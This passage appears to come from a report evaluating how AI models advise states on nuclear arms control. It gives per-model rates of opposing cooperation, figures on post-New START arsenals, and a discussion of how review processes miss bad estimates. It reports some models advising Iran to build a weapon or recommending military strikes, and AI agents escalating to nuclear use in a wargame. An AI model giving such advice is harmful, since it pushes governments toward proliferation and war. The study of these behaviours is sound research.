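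| Model | Advising any state | Advising the United States | Advising China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54% | 64% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53% | 56% | 67% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 41% | 43% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 86% | 75% |
| GLM-4.7 | 72% | 77% | 92% |
| GPT-5.2 | 44% | 49% | 50% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 48% | 53% | 48% |
| Qwen3-235B | 52% | 51% | 61% |

GLM and Gemini advised against cooperation about 70 percent of the time. Gemini was also the model most likely to recommend no escalation in a crisis, so a government that chose it for that reason might still get advice against cooperating on treaties.

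Llama picked the second option 65 percent of the time. Because the order of the options was random, this kind of bias pulls a model's result toward 50 percent and can hide a real preference. Gemini and GLM showed no clear sign of it, so their results are easier to trust.

The arms-control questions allowed only yes or no, which left out conditional agreement, the most common kind of diplomatic answer. When the team repeated three of the questions with "None of the above" as an extra option, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, each time proposing to cooperate on certain conditions. Many of the original refusals may therefore have meant "not on these terms", though three scenarios are too few to say how many. The wording may also have affected the answers. Every arms-control question included an official's opinion, such as a warning that a test ban could help rivals, and the team had no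 version without one for comparison.

At least 99 percent of each model's answers opposed acquiring nuclear weapons. The largest exception among the published country results was Qwen, which advised Iran to build a weapon in 17 percent of its answers about that country. But all of these questions concerned states without nuclear weapons, so the result is not evidence that models would oppose a build-up by a nuclear-armed state.

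When advising on how to stop another state's nuclear programme, every model chose the middle option most often, in 51 to 67 percent of answers. In one scenario, the middle option was covert sabotage and the strongest was a military attack. The models chose the strongest option in fewer than 10 percent of answers overall, but in 22 percent when advising Israel.

Jensen and colleagues report that some AI models in a 2024 wargame led by Juan-Pablo Rivera developed arms-race dynamics that in rare cases ended in nuclear use. The game covered only 14 days, while real weapons programmes take decades, so it offers limited evidence about building weapons.

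### Arsenals after New START

Kristensen and Korda estimate that the world had 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. That total is still falling, but only because the United States and Russia are dismantling retired warheads. The number available for use rose by about 130 in a year, to 9,745.

| State | Warheads available for use | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | About 4,400 | Replacing Soviet-era weapons |
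| United States | About 3,700 | Stable number, replacing nearly all weapons |
| China | About 620 | Growing |
| France | About 290 | Increase planned |
| United Kingdom | About 225 | Has raised its ceiling to 260 |
| India | About 190 | Growing |
| Pakistan | About 170 | Stable, likely to grow |
| Israel | About 90 | Stable number, modernising |
| North Korea | About 60 | Growing |

China may have around 1,500 warheads by 2035, according to Schwartz and Horowitz.

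New START, a treaty signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 700 deployed ICBMs, submarine missiles and heavy bombers. It expired on 5 February 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* says both countries seem poised to deploy more weapons.

The treaty's last years show that offering to cooperate on conditions can have the same result as refusing. When President Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023, the conditions for resuming it included an end to American support for Ukraine, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Putin later offered to respect the main limits for another year. President Trump did not accept, and the administration called for talks that would include China, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). China had traditionally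 insisted that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first. An AI system that recommends conditions should therefore also estimate whether the other side would accept them.

On 19 November 2026 the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that they announced no steps toward limits.

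Lewis proposes that each country pledge to stay within New START's limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. By the latest available counts, the United States has 659, Russia 540 and China about 492, or about 642 if China loaded every launcher. No country would have to make cuts, and the missiles and bombers could be counted by satellite. Lewis concedes that the pledge would not limit warheads. The realistic alternative for now is no limit, but an AI model might advise against the pledge if it compared it with a perfect treaty.

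### When modernisation reduces the danger

Refusing to replace old weapons can also be dangerous, because they wear out. The new American missile submarines are about 17 months late, so the Navy may have to extend the lives of up to five old ones. If the old submarines failed before the new ones arrived, the United States would depend more on silos that an enemy can find, and a president would have more reason to launch quickly.

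Modernisation helps most when it makes weapons harder to destroy but no better for a surprise attack. Putting several warheads on a silo-based missile does the opposite. If destroying a silo takes two warheads, an attacker must use two to destroy a single-warhead missile, but the same two could destroy ten warheads on one missile. The owner of the ten-warhead missile therefore has a strong reason to fire first. China does not seem to have put multiple warheads on the missiles in its three new silo fields, so adding them could make its forces more powerful and a crisis more dangerous.

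Missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads pose a similar problem. They may cost less than two separate types, so software that looks for the cheapest option might recommend them. But an enemy who sees one coming cannot tell which warhead it carries.

Better warning systems can expose false alarms, but they can also make a government confident enough to plan on launching before the enemy's missiles land. Su and colleagues warn that a state that fears falling behind in AI might also diversify its nuclear forces.

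### Whether slow review catches bad advice

Correcting the missile-gap estimate took nearly four years, and careful review was not enough without new evidence. In the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, the agencies reported an extensive re-examination of all the available evidence since February 1960. Yet the CIA still forecast 150 missiles for mid-1961, well within the earlier range. The Army and Navy cut their forecast to 50, which was more accurate, but the agencies still disagreed. Day's *Of myths and missiles* reports that the first successful Corona spy satellite, flown in August 1960, helped to narrow the range, and that further intelligence resolved the uncertainty late in 1961.

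By then the government had begun to commit money and factories based on the estimate. Lewis points out that weapons increases are hard to stop once governments have included them in their plans. Suppose an annual review has a 30 percent chance of catching an error. Four reviews have a 76 percent chance of catching it. But if the government signs the main contract after two reviews, there is a 49 percent chance that neither has caught the error, and correcting the estimate later may not cancel the contract.

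AI could make errors easier to accept, because one system may later retrieve another's summary as if it were a separate source. Over several years, the summaries could also drop the original estimate's range and the dissents. A reader who saw only "150 missiles" in 1960 would not have known that the Army and Navy expected 50.

Software could also spread corrections faster. If satellite images showed that 150 silos were empty, a program could find every plan that had counted them as loaded and recalculate that plan's requirements the same day. This would work only if planners had recorded which estimates each plan relied on.

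It also requires new evidence, some of which is now harder to get. Kristensen and Korda say nuclear-armed states are generally becoming less open about their arsenals, and the end of New START removed an official source of figures. The last launcher totals that the United States and Russia exchanged date from September 2022.
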